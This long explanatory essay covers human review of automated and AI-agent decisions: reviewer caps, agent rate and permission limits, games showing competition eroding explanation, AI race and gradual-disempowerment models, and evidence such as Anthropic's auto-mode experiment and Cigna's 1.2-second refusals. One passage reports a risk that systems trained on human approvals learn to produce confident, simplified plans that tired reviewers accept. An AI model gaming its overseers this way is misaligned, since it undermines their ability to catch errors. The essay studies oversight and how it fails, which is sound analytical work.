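1. Software counts features such as claims, pages and references, and divides each count by the median for past submissions. It treats anything below one as one and multiplies the results. In the simplest version, an application with twice the usual claims, pages and references scores 2 × 2 × 2 = 8.
2. The institution caps the total time its reviewers spend, for example at 100 hours a week, and carries unfinished cases over.
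3. A submitter with a verified identity can send in a limited number of ordinary-sized submissions freely. Each extra or oversized one costs a verified person some time. In Naito's illustration, that person waits at an office for two hours, or for 16 if the score is eight times the threshold.

Somebody with 100,000 oversized drafts would have to wait 100,000 separate times. Naito prefers a wait to a fee because a fee high enough to deter a rich company would shut out many others. The company can still hire people to wait, so the wait deters only submissions worth less than those people's wages. He doesn't recommend the waiting room as it stands, but uses it to show that an institution can limit submissions without judging their content or using reviewers' time.

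The cap keeps reviewers within their hours even when the score badly underestimates how long a case will take, but it doesn't guarantee a short queue. In the example, the backlog still grows by 100 cases a day under a 40-hour cap unless the agency also admits fewer cases. Naito proves that if demand keeps growing by a fixed percentage, the institution can keep the backlog bounded only by letting the share it admits fall towards zero. The cap therefore protects the quality of review but harms the people waiting for it.

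Naito also ran 100,000 simulations with assumed values. The median institution became overloaded in year 5 if it only strengthened supervision, and in year 8 if it adopted the whole design. If submitters learned to get around the score within about six years, the design came out ahead in fewer than half of the runs. He thinks they might do so in one or two. Patent applicants have adapted to simpler rules. After the European Patent Office introduced fees for excess claims in 2008, they filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection.

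The limit on submissions per person looks more reliable. In simulations where review time per submission didn't grow, it prevented overload for all 30 years. But every simulation started with at least half of the capacity unused, and the limit allowed volume to double at most, so this result follows from the assumptions. The same limit would help an already overloaded office much less. Nobody has tried the full design, and the simulations can't show how real applicants would respond.

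### When reviewers reach their limit

Companies that run their own agents can use a simpler rule. Reid and colleagues propose that an organisation set a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer, at each level of risk, over a given period. If the load exceeds that maximum, the organisation must slow its agents, pause low-priority ones or add reviewers. In the queue example, the company could slow all its agents by a fifth, pause the agents that generate 100 of the 500 cases, or increase its review staff by a quarter.

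Slowing down helps only if the agents make fewer decisions each day. If the company just holds each decision for a day before passing it on, reviewers still receive 500 cases a day.

Reid and colleagues would track the age of the queue, approvals per hour, the time reviewers spend on each item, how often they override the system, and how many seeded errors they catch. The report gives no figure for a sustainable load, which probably varies widely between tasks. Naito suggests that an organisation use its own records to plot daily workload against error rates, then stay safely below the point where errors start to rise.

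### Rate, permissions and irreversible actions

A company can limit how fast its agents work, what they have permission to do, or which actions they can take without approval. Suppose its agents take 10,000 actions a day and 500 of them need human review, including 150 large refunds. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that only 0.8% of agent actions appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, 80 of the 10,000 would be irreversible, and the table assumes that all 80 are among the 500.

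| Limit | Agent actions per day | Actions that need a reviewer | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 500 | Backlog grows by 100 a day |
| Rate: agents run a fifth slower | 8,000 | 400 | 1,900 actions that needed no review don't happen that day |
| Permissions: agents can't issue large refunds | 9,850 | 350 | Employees issue 150 refunds themselves, or customers go without |
| Approval for irreversible actions only | 10,000 | 80 | 420 actions that people used to review go ahead unread |

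A rate limit is the bluntest option because it slows harmless work as much as dangerous work. It is also the easiest to apply, since nobody has to decide which actions are dangerous.

Taking away a permission reduces the number of reviews, but it may not reduce the work. If issuing a refund takes an employee as long as reviewing one, people still have 500 things to do. The company saves time only if it can do without the task, or if it narrows the permission until the action no longer needs review, for instance by letting agents refund up to €50. Reid and colleagues point out that such tight limits confine agents to narrow, procedural tasks. An article on Mondaq similarly advises businesses, when assigning whole jobs, to start with simple agents whose mistakes people can repair and to move to complex, high-consequence work only with a compelling business case and a very experienced team.

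Requiring approval only for irreversible actions saves the most reviewing in this example, but it relies on somebody noticing other mistakes while they can still be undone. A company can correct a wrong price in its own database a week later, but to get out of a contract its agent has made with another firm, it needs that firm's cooperation or a court. Reid and colleagues would therefore also have people review actions that have a high impact, reach outside the organisation, are new to the system, or come with low confidence, though each added category brings back some of the 420.

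*Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes a design in which agents do routine work without approval within declared limits, but a person must approve certain predefined actions. An agent can also ask for help when it is uncertain, and the software coordinating the agents can trigger a review when costs mount or behaviour looks unusual. None of these rules sets the number of reviews in advance, so a day when many things go wrong may produce far more requests than a normal one, just when reviewers most need time to think. A company that sizes its review team for the average day will have too few reviewers on such a day.

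### Delay, human error and good cases kept out

A decision that waits for review can hurt someone even if the reviewer changes nothing. Holding a case is worthwhile only if:

> error rate × detection rate × harm of a wrong decision > harm of the wait

If the software is wrong in 2% of cases and reviewers catch half of its mistakes, holding every decision for review is justified only if a wrong decision does more than 100 times as much harm as the wait. If it is wrong in 20% of cases and reviewers catch 80% of its mistakes, a wrong decision needs to do only about six times as much harm. The harm of the wait also grows with the backlog. A patent applicant may hardly notice an extra week, but a family waiting for a benefit payment could miss its rent. If the person can easily appeal, a wrong decision does less harm, which weakens the case for waiting for review.

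Human decision-makers also make mistakes, so a cap that sends cases back to them may increase errors. Naito replies in *The Supervision Paradox* that AI may do worse in practice than in controlled tests, and that working with AI can make people worse at spotting errors. These are reasons to measure error rates in real use, but they don't show that people would make fewer errors than AI.

Another reply in *Flow-by-Flow* is that the total number of serious failures matters more than the error rate. If AI triples the applications to an agency and better screening halves its error rate, harmful approvals still rise by half. The arithmetic is right but leaves out the benefits. An agency that goes from 1,000 decisions with 2% wrong to 3,000 with 1% wrong makes 30 mistakes instead of 20, but also 2,970 correct decisions instead of 980. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the extra decisions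 are worth. Deciding 2,000 more speculative patent applications would do little for most people, but 2,000 more benefit claims may come from people who need the money.

Caps can also exclude good cases along with bad ones. SocArXiv, a free online archive for social science papers, stopped accepting most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025. Its director, Cohen (2026), writes that the pause was partly meant to ease the pressure on moderators. SocArXiv accepted some empirical research on AI in society case by case, but otherwise turned away papers testing AI models, however careful they were. In 2026, the preprint server arXiv instead limited each person to two new submissions per month. This spreads the burden more evenly, but it still stops an honest researcher from submitting three finished papers in the same month.

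Naito answers that overloaded institutions ration their attention anyway, by making people wait, by skimming, or by trusting applicants from well-known organisations. People can at least contest an open rule. This argument is good for journals, whose authors can usually publish elsewhere, but much weaker for courts, where Naito accepts that a cap per person would be far harder to justify because people have a right to be heard. He would exempt urgent proceedings from any delay and give waivers to people who can't bear the burden because of disability, distance or income.

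The argument for a cap is most convincing where mistakes are severe and hard to undo, waiting does little harm, and the additional decisions have little value. Examples include speculative patent applications and agents' changes to a live database that can wait until morning. The argument against a cap fits benefit payments, blocks on suspected fraud and the removal of violent threats, because delay harms people and someone can often correct a mistake afterwards.

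Many decisions fall between these groups because a wrong refusal does lasting harm and so does a long wait. For these, an agency can cap only the refusals. Its software can approve any number of claims but refuse no more than reviewers can read, as some American states already require a clinician to decide before an insurer refuses care. If 150 of the 500 daily cases are refusals, the same reviewers have 16 minutes for each instead of six, and the other 350 people don't wait. The agency loses money on wrongly approved claims. A bank may find it harder to accept such a cap, because bad loans cost it money and a competitor can refuse the same applicants without paying anyone to read their files.

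## The argument that competition penalises explanation and review

A bank that pays people to read every loan refusal has costs that a competitor can avoid. If it charges borrowers for the reading, some will go to the competitor, and if it doesn't, it earns less on each loan. The fifth view holds that this pressure will gradually remove explanation and human review from competitive markets, even where managers think both are worth having. Hearings, audits, AI reviewers and caps on decisions are all vulnerable, because each has a cost that a rival can avoid.

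The argument has four premises:

1. Explaining and reviewing decisions costs money or time.
2. Buyers can see a system's price and speed, but not that a safeguard is missing.
3. Part of the harm from wrong decisions falls on people other than the firm and its customers.
4. A firm that keeps the safeguards therefore loses business to one that drops them.

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) make a similar case about AI safety in general. They point out that consumers can't judge the safety of aviation software for themselves, and that complex AI is harder to judge because even experts struggle to explain its decisions. A lack of explanation therefore makes it harder for buyers to notice a product's other shortcomings.

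If buyers could see the missing safeguard and bore all the harm themselves, they would pay less for the careless firm's product, and competition would reward the careful firm. This can fail if either condition is not met. Someone choosing a social network may suffer from its mistakes but can't tell in advance how well it reviews its decisions. A bank may know that credit-scoring software gives no usable reasons and buy it anyway, because the refused applicants bear most of the harm.

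Organisations can also abandon review without competitive pressure. The managers of Australia's Robodebt scheme favoured volume over accuracy, although no rival agency was competing for their welfare recipients. The argument about competition concerns whether a firm that wants to explain and review its decisions can do so and remain competitive.

### A game with two firms

Suppose two firms sell similar decision software, and each chooses whether to explain its decisions or skip the explanations. Their yearly profits, in millions of euros, are:

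| | Firm B explains | Firm B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A explains** | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 6, B earns 13 |
| **Firm A skips** | A earns 13, B earns 6 | A earns 8, B earns 8 |

If B explains, A earns 13 by skipping and 10 by explaining. If B skips, A earns 8 by skipping and 6 by explaining. A therefore earns more by skipping whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both firms skip and earn 8 each, although each would have earned 10 if both had explained.

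The firms' lost profit isn't in itself a reason for anyone else to worry. As Askell and colleagues note, a price war also leaves firms worse off than if they had cooperated, but customers mostly benefit. Skipping explanations is worse than a price war because it harms people who can't find out why a bank refused them, and the table doesn't include their losses.

A penalty for skipping can change the result, but it has to be large enough:

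| Expected penalty for skipping | If the rival explains | If the rival skips | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Skip (13 against 10) | Skip (8 against 6) | Both skip |
| 2.5 | Skip (10.5 against 10) | Explain (6 against 5.5) | One explains and the other skips |
| 4 | Explain (10 against 9) | Explain (6 against 4) | Both explain |

Only an expected penalty above 3 makes explaining the better choice in every case. A firm that considers only its profits will compare that 3 with:

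> expected penalty = chance of detection × fine

To deter firms from skipping review, a regulator that catches half of offenders has to set the fine above €6 million. If it catches one in ten, the fine has to be above €30 million, and if it catches one in a hundred, above €300 million. A firm worth €100 million can't pay €300 million, so no fine will deter it unless the regulator catches more than 3% of offenders.

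The penalty may also come too late to influence anyone. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a game from earlier research in which two companies race for about nine rounds on average. A safe choice moves a company forward by 1 and an unsafe choice by 1.5, and the unsafe choice has the higher payoff in every round. Its only drawback is a risk of losing all the company's winnings at the end, which depends on how often the company chose it. A manager who expects to change jobs after three rounds has little reason to care about that risk.

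Customers can create the same incentive as a regulator. If they pay a firm an extra 4 for explained decisions, the firm earns 14 by explaining when its rival also explains and 10 when its rival skips, so explaining is more profitable than skipping in both cases. Penalties and premiums add up, so an expected fine of 2 and a premium of 1.5 are enough together, though neither would be alone. But if the firms compete the premium away once both offer explanations, each will again be tempted to skip.

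### Races to build AI

The game's profits are assumed, but researchers who study AI races ask what makes carelessness attractive. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

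Teams also differ from ordinary competitors in how much they mind losing. The model calls this enmity, *e*. At 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses:

> safety level = μ / (e × number of teams), up to a maximum of 1

The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster when μ is 1:

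| | Nobody knows any capabilities | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In these examples, more teams and more enmity between them raise the risk. More surprisingly, the risk also rises when teams know how close their rivals are, because a leader who can see a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead.

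These percentages depend on the strong assumptions that the winner takes everything, each team chooses its safety level only once, and each unit of safety means giving up one unit of capability. Competition in credit scoring doesn't end when one bank gets ahead, and a bank that comes second still has customers. Askell and colleagues also acknowledge that being first may not be much of an advantage, since a later firm can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. If so, firms have less reason to neglect safety for speed, although explanation could still cost money.

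*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time and react to each other. The firms risk a disaster whenever the more advanced one gets too far ahead of safety research, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. If the risk is low, they race. If it is high, racing at full speed forever is not an equilibrium, and the firms can restrain themselves without a government. At intermediate risk, either outcome is possible. Secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm can build up a lead before its rival responds.

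Information has different effects in the two models because they describe different situations. In a single contest, a team that knows a rival is close has a reason to take risks. Over many rounds, seeing what a rival does also lets a team punish cheating. Explanation and review mostly fit the second situation, since firms make these decisions repeatedly.

Adding a shared danger to the two-firm game, so that both firms lose 4 if either skips explanation, makes explaining the better choice when the rival explains (10 against 9). Skipping is still better when the rival skips (4 against 2), because the firm then loses the 4 whatever it does. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) derives a harsher version, in which a catastrophe that hurts all competitors equally has no effect on their decisions.

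Askell and colleagues add that trust matters. With the shared loss of 4, a firm does better by explaining only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to explain. Below that threshold, two firms that would both prefer to explain may both skip explaining because neither trusts the other. Trust would not help in the original game, where a firm does better by skipping even if its rival is certain to explain.

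In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms slow down because a disaster would end their own profits. An ordinary wrong decision, such as wrongly refusing a loan, is unlikely to produce this kind of mutual restraint because it ruins neither the bank that made it nor its competitor.

### Selection and gradual disempowerment

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition can remove oversight without anyone choosing to remove it. Natural selection needs only variation, some resemblance between generations, and differences in how fast variants spread. AI systems meet all three conditions, because developers build different ones, base new versions on old ones, and copy those that do well. Hendrycks expects people to check AI outputs carefully at first, then stop after months or years without needing to correct anything.

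The same reasoning applies to firms. Suppose half of a market belongs to firms that keep human review and grow by 5% a year, and half to firms that have dropped it and grow by 10%. After 20 years, the firms without review will have about 72% of the market, even if no firm changes its policy. Persuading individual managers of the value of review wouldn't help much if their firms kept losing market share.

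But selection favours whatever the market and the law reward. If fines or lost customers cut the careless firms' growth to 4%, the careful firms gradually take over. Hendrycks's evidence can also be read differently. He contrasts Deep Blue, the 1997 chess program whose rules people could inspect, with AlphaZero, which taught itself and plays better but is much harder to understand. Developers presumably switched because the new method worked better, so this is evidence that people will give up transparency for performance. It is weaker evidence that they would give it up to save a few cents per decision.

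In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the argument from companies to the institutions that might restrain them. They expect companies that keep strict human oversight to fall behind those that hand control to AI. The companies that get ahead can then spend their profits on influencing politics and public opinion, which makes it harder to pass or keep rules that require oversight. A government that relies on taxing AI companies instead of workers may also have less reason to listen to voters.

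They also point out that the more valuable the activity a rule prevents, the stronger the incentive to get around it. In the two-firm game, a firm gains at most €3 million by skipping review. If AI improves until unsupervised decisions are worth an extra €10 million, a regulator that catches one offender in ten has to raise its fine from €30 million to €100 million to have the same effect. A law with a fixed fine may therefore work for years and then stop working.

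This version assumes the most, because it requires AI to become better than people at most kinds of work and human influence to depend largely on people being economically useful. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026) criticises such accounts for assuming that technological progress continues without interruption. A bank can skip explanations to save money today even if neither requirement is met, so someone can accept the two-firm game and still doubt the larger forecast.

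### The reply that explanation pays for itself

All these versions treat explanation as a cost, and defenders of explanation reply that it may save a firm more than it costs. It can win customers, expose faults before they spread, and help the firm avoid or defend lawsuits. What counts is the net cost:

> net cost = cost of explaining − extra sales − savings from finding faults early − liability avoided

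Suppose a firm makes a million decisions a year and spends €0.50 on explaining each, or €500,000 in total. A fault causes 100 wrong decisions a day, and each one costs the firm €50 to put right. If the explanations let staff find the fault after five days instead of 30, they prevent 2,500 wrong decisions and save €125,000. With four such faults a year, the explanations pay for themselves even if they attract no new customers. With a fifth, the firm would lose money by skipping them, even if its competitors did the same.

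If each wrong decision costs the firm only €5, and the person affected bears the rest, the firm needs to catch 40 faults a year to break even. The explanations prevent the same harm in both cases. The reply is therefore strongest where the firm pays for its own mistakes.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which several firms build products on one company's language model. A travel agency, for example, might use the model for a chatbot and lose its reputation if the chatbot gives bad legal advice. A firm that makes its chatbot safer has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals, so competition generally leads these firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The company that supplies the model may invest too little, because it doesn't receive the full benefit of making the model safer.

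This is a good counterexample to the claim that competition always erodes safety, but firms in Tsoy's model face fines or lose reputation when they cause accidents, and the model leaves out catastrophes. Firms could also invest more in safety than the industry would like and still not invest enough to protect the public.

It is less clear how much customers will pay for explanations. Osaka University's *AI assistants offer challenging choice* (2024) reports that Japanese consumers valued transparency in an AI assistant more than performance. According to the Technical University of Munich, another survey experiment, *Consumers are willing to pay a price for explainable, but not for green AI*, also found that people value explainable AI, but minor costs were enough to offset that value. People who say in a survey that they want transparency may behave differently when they have to find and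 compare real products.

Demand for explanations may also come at a bad time for firms. *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (2021) found that people didn't much like counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed the result, except after a bad outcome such as a refused loan. By then the applicant has already chosen the bank, and the bank has decided not to lend to her. She may badly want an explanation, but the bank is unlikely to profit from her that year.

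Even customers who want explanations from the start may not get complete ones. Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers*, model two firms whose customers like explanations, and assume that providing them costs nothing. Where customers choose mainly by explanation and the firms explain in different ways, both firms settle on:

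> share explained = 1 − 1 / (36 × cost of quality × how much customers mind a poor explanation)

If the two factors multiply to 1, each firm explains 97%, and if they multiply to 0.1, it explains 72%. The firms don't explain fully because that would make their products more alike and force them to compete harder on price. Competition can thus limit explanation even when the premise about cost is false.

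Mohammadi and colleagues find that a legal duty to explain generally leaves society at least as well off as a voluntary scheme, provided the regulator chooses the right level. But requiring full explanations can push both firms in their model into losses, so they leave the market and customers get nothing. The result depends on the model's assumption that explanation distinguishes products, and it may not apply where customers choose mainly by quality.

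### When each side is right

The competitive argument is most convincing when the decision affects someone other than the firm's customer, mistakes are hard to trace, and a small difference in price or speed wins a lot of business. The reply is most convincing when mistakes cost the firm money, customers buy repeatedly and can compare quality, and the software produces reasons with little extra work, as a lender's points table does.

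A bank has more reason to investigate some of its lending software's mistakes than others. It loses money when the software approves people who don't repay, so it has a good reason to find out why. If the software refuses people who would have repaid, the bank misses out on some interest without noticing, while the applicants may lose a house. Without outside pressure, the bank may study its bad approvals closely and tell refused applicants very little.

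A firm can also keep its explanations to itself. Its engineers need to know why the software failed, but they can learn that from an internal log, and a clear letter to the applicant might only help her sue. The savings from finding faults early therefore give the firm much more reason to explain decisions to its engineers than to the people affected.

Competition threatens human review more than it threatens explanation, because more reviews require more reviewers, while software can generate more explanations cheaply. A firm under competitive pressure could keep sending explanations long after it had stopped paying anyone to read them.

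### Which number each remedy changes

If competition does penalise explanation, a remedy has to change the profits in the game or the conditions under which firms play it:

| Remedy | What it changes | When explaining pays |
|---|---|---|
| Common legal duty | Lowers the 13 and the 8 that a firm earns by skipping | The expected fine is above 3 |
| Liability | Lowers the same numbers, but may also lower the 10 and the 6 | Skipping costs over 3 more in compensation than explaining |
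| Procurement rules | Raise the 10 and the 6 that a firm earns by explaining | Each firm's share of the contracts is worth over 3 |
| Agreement between firms | Makes a year at 13 lead to many years at 8 | Firms care enough about later years |
| Coordination between states | Stops firms from avoiding the fine by moving | The fine is above 3 wherever they could move |

With a common legal duty, a careful firm no longer has to worry about a careless rival. If the expected fine is 4, both firms explain, neither pays the fine, and each earns 10 instead of 8. Firms may therefore ask for a rule that restricts them. Askell and colleagues give the example of Microsoft, which called for regulation of facial recognition in 2018. They also think strict rules and liability are the most plausible reason drug companies, which also profit from being first, don't race to the bottom on safety.

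The duty has to cover false explanations as well as missing ones, because a law that requires only a notice may lead firms to fake the explanations they used to skip. If inspectors catch 90% of missing notices, a fine of €3.4 million is enough to deter firms from skipping them. If inspectors catch only 5% of plausible but unfaithful notices, and faking saves as much as skipping, the fine has to be above €60 million.

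Liability rises with the amount of harm, so a court doesn't need to decide in advance which explanations are worth having. But an explanation can give a victim the evidence she needs to win. Suppose each firm's mistakes do €20 million of harm, and victims recover 15% of it (€3 million) from a firm that explains but only 5% (€1 million) from one that doesn't. Liability then raises the gain from not explaining, for a firm whose rival explains, from €3 million to €5 million. Courts could reverse this effect by presuming that a firm was at fault if it can't explain its decision.

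*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) warns that many firms fear falling behind their competitors more than they fear rare, very large legal claims. It suggests requiring developers of the most advanced AI to carry insurance against catastrophes, so that insurers would insist on minimum precautions. Insurance helps if insurers charge careless firms higher annual premiums, because those firms then pay for the risk before anything goes wrong.

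A large buyer can use procurement rules to create the premium for explanation that ordinary customers won't pay. Suppose public agencies buy only from firms that explain, and these contracts add €8 million of profit, split between the firms that qualify. If both firms explain, each earns €14 million, more than the €13 million it would earn by skipping. If only one explains, it also earns €14 million (6 plus 8), while the other earns €13 million. But if the contracts add only €5 million, one firm explains to win them and the other skips to serve everybody else. Public agencies then get explanations, but applicants at private banks may not.

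An agreement between firms to explain their decisions depends on how much they value future profit. If one firm stops explaining its decisions, it earns 3 more this year, but its rival then stops too, and both earn 8 a year instead of 10 from then on. The agreement holds if each firm values next year's profit at 60% or more of this year's and expects to face the same rival indefinitely. If the rival takes two years to notice the cheating, the threshold rises to about 77%. The firms can still compete on price and quality, though they would need to keep the agreement narrow so that it doesn't become a way to fix prices.

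Askell and colleagues compare two such schemes in other industries. American nuclear operators inspect each other through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and experts generally consider this more successful than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme. One possible reason is that the nuclear scheme has an agreement with a government regulator that can monitor it and impose serious sanctions. An agreement between firms may therefore work best when breaking it carries a penalty, which also reduces the need for trust.

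National penalties are weaker if firms can leave. If moving abroad costs a firm 2, it will move before paying an expected fine of 4, so the fine can't deter it. A country can avoid much of this problem by applying the duty to every firm that makes decisions about its residents, wherever the firm is based. A lender that still wants the same borrowers can't escape such a rule by moving its office. The country's own firms may still lose foreign customers to rivals that don't have to explain anything, unless the rule covers only decisions made at home.

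States can face the same choice as the two firms. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if only some countries limit AI to protect human influence, the countries where people have the least influence may end up with the strongest economies. A treaty could give each government some assurance that the others will keep their rules. Governments would still have to check that the others enforce them, since a country can keep a strict law and quietly stop inspecting firms.

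## What human reviewers catch when the volume is high

A firm that stops paying reviewers loses little protection if they were catching few mistakes. Organisations can easily count how many cases reviewers read, but they can measure how many wrong decisions reviewers catch only if someone knows in advance which decisions are wrong. Few organisations arrange this. The largest recent test comes from a company that sells a product and may benefit from the result.

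### One dangerous command per session

In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in support of making auto mode, its AI reviewer, the default in Claude Code. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in an environment built for the study, where they approved or refused the agent's commands one at a time. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the vendor was measuring.

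They refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused six that auto mode allowed. The rest of the table follows from those numbers:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Auto mode blocked** | 137 | 800 | 937 |
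| **Auto mode allowed** | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| **Total** | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Together, auto mode and the testers would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. A company that already used auto mode would have gained less than one percentage point by also having these testers review every command. If the testers' misses had been independent of auto mode's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it let through, instead of six. People and models made fairly different mistakes in forecasting, but here the testers did worse on the commands auto mode missed than on the rest.

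Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. The obvious explanation is approval fatigue, the decline in attention as a person approves one item after another. Unless the vendor chose the position of the dangerous command at random, the late group may also have contained more careless people, because testers who click through everything reach the fiftieth prompt sooner than those who read.

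The testers weren't working on their own projects, which could have affected the result in either direction. Someone whose own files are at risk may read more carefully. But people who know they are being evaluated may pay more attention than a tired programmer at home.

A detection rate also means little without a false alarm rate, since a reviewer who refuses everything catches every dangerous command. Anthropic gives no false alarm rate for either side of this experiment. Still, auto mode blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions in the company's earlier test, so it probably didn't do better just by refusing a lot. I would be wary of applying the 13.6% figure to loan officers or content moderators, but the experiment is good evidence that people who know how to code can approve most of the dangerous commands they review.

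### Plans, commands and interruptions

Claude Code users refuse about 3% of permission requests in ordinary use, but when Claude shows them a plan before it starts work, they reject 39%. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people think harder about plans. They may, since a plan is something a person can compare with what she wanted, and she sees far fewer plans than commands. But a rejection isn't necessarily a caught mistake:

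> share rejected = (share wrong × detection rate) + (share right × false alarm rate)

If 39% of plans and 3% of commands needed changing, a perfect reviewer would produce these same figures. Users may also reject a workable plan because they prefer another approach. The gap therefore doesn't measure how much better people are at reviewing plans than commands, though it suggests that they haven't stopped reviewing altogether.

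Approving a plan also helps only as far as the agent follows it. A user can approve a sensible plan to tidy a database and never see the command that deletes the wrong table. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests.

Many commands run without human review. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. About half of the active users of the command-line version have written rules that let some system commands run without asking, and many of those rules are broad enough to allow almost anything. If a quarter of dangerous commands ran without a prompt and users caught 13.6% of the rest, they would catch about 10% overall.

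Some users who stop approving each action may still be watching for problems. In a February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, while those with around 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time. The experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. A turn is the stretch between Claude starting work and stopping. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee Claude but have moved from approving each action to intervening when something goes wrong.

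That is plausible, but part of the rise may be automatic. A user who is asked to approve each command can refuse at the prompt and seldom needs to interrupt, so switching off the prompts turns some refusals into interruptions. People who stay for 750 sessions also aren't a random sample of those who start.

In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, Claude classified only 32% as people supplying missing technical context or corrections, and 17% as people stopping Claude because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other people had already got the help they needed or wanted to do the next step themselves. If the 32% holds for experienced users, they correct Claude or add context in about 3% of turns. Nobody counted the turns in which users should have interrupted but didn't, so the study gives no detection rate.

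An interruption must also come in time. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, short enough for a user to watch in full, but by early January 2026 the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes. A user who steps away during a turn that long can still reverse an edit when she returns, but not a message already sent to a customer.

Careless approvals could also make later models harder to oversee. Mitchell and colleagues warn that if a developer trains a system on approvals as a sign of success, the system may learn to produce confident summaries and simplified plans that tired people accept. This could happen without any developer intending it. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk and don't show that it has happened to a particular product.

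### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The best-known example of fast review outside software comes from American health insurance. In 2023, the investigative news organisation ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PXDX, a system at Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers. Software compares the diagnosis on a claim with a list of tests and treatments that Cigna accepts for that diagnosis. If they don't match, the claim goes to a company doctor to refuse. Former employees said the doctors signed these refusals in batches without opening the patients' files.

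Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At six minutes each, the claims would have taken 30,000 hours, the work of 125 doctors reading six hours a day for 40 working days. According to the company's own scorecard, one medical director refused 121,000 claims in two months.

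If the reporting is right, Cigna's doctors presumably caught almost none of the wrong refusals, because nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds. The reporting doesn't show how many refusals were wrong. The software flagged claims using a fixed list, and Cigna may have been entitled to refuse most of them.

Cigna wrongly refused to pay for a $350 blood test for Nick van Terheyden, a doctor whose own physician suspected that he lacked vitamin D. The test confirmed the deficiency, but Cigna called the test medically unnecessary. On appeal, a second company doctor upheld the refusal because the records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PXDX refusal, so it would have learned little about its mistakes from appeals.

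Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete, and denied that its doctors refused claims without examining them. It said the system speeds up payment for routine screenings and does not deny anyone care, because the review happens after treatment. Patients have sued, and a federal judge let part of their proposed class action proceed, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat*. The two sides were still collecting evidence in August 2026, when they asked for more time in *Kisting Leung et al v. Cigna Corp* (2026).

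Reading the files cost Cigna more than refusing the claims saved, so more conscientious doctors wouldn't have solved its problem. In 2014 the company considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list, expecting to refuse about 17,800 more claims a year and save roughly $2.4 million, or $135 per refusal. Until then, it had paid every claim for the test without looking. Former executives said that processing an ordinary medical refusal could cost a few hundred dollars. An insurer that reads each file before refusing a claim for treatment this cheap loses money, so the realistic alternative to refusing such claims unread may be paying them unread. Patients would presumably prefer that, though everyone's premiums would have to cover the unnecessary tests.

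### Job centres, lenders and a trading desk

Cigna's doctors had almost no time for each case. Poland's employment clerks met the people concerned, but according to early statistics in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, they changed the software's choice of support category in just under 1% of cases. The main reasons were again lack of time and fear of supervisors.

The Polish clerks overrode the software in only 1% of decisions, but they didn't seem to think it was nearly always right. In an official evaluation, 44% of local job centres said that profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% said that the system should change. The Polish figure is therefore more informative than the 95% agreement rate in the Spanish police system, where there was no comparable sign of what officers privately thought. The 1% may understate how much the clerks intervened, because they entered the interview answers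 themselves, choosing from lists such as 22 possible obstacles to finding work, and could perhaps pick a different answer to get a different result. AlgorithmWatch says that staff sometimes adjusted decisions to suit the jobseeker.

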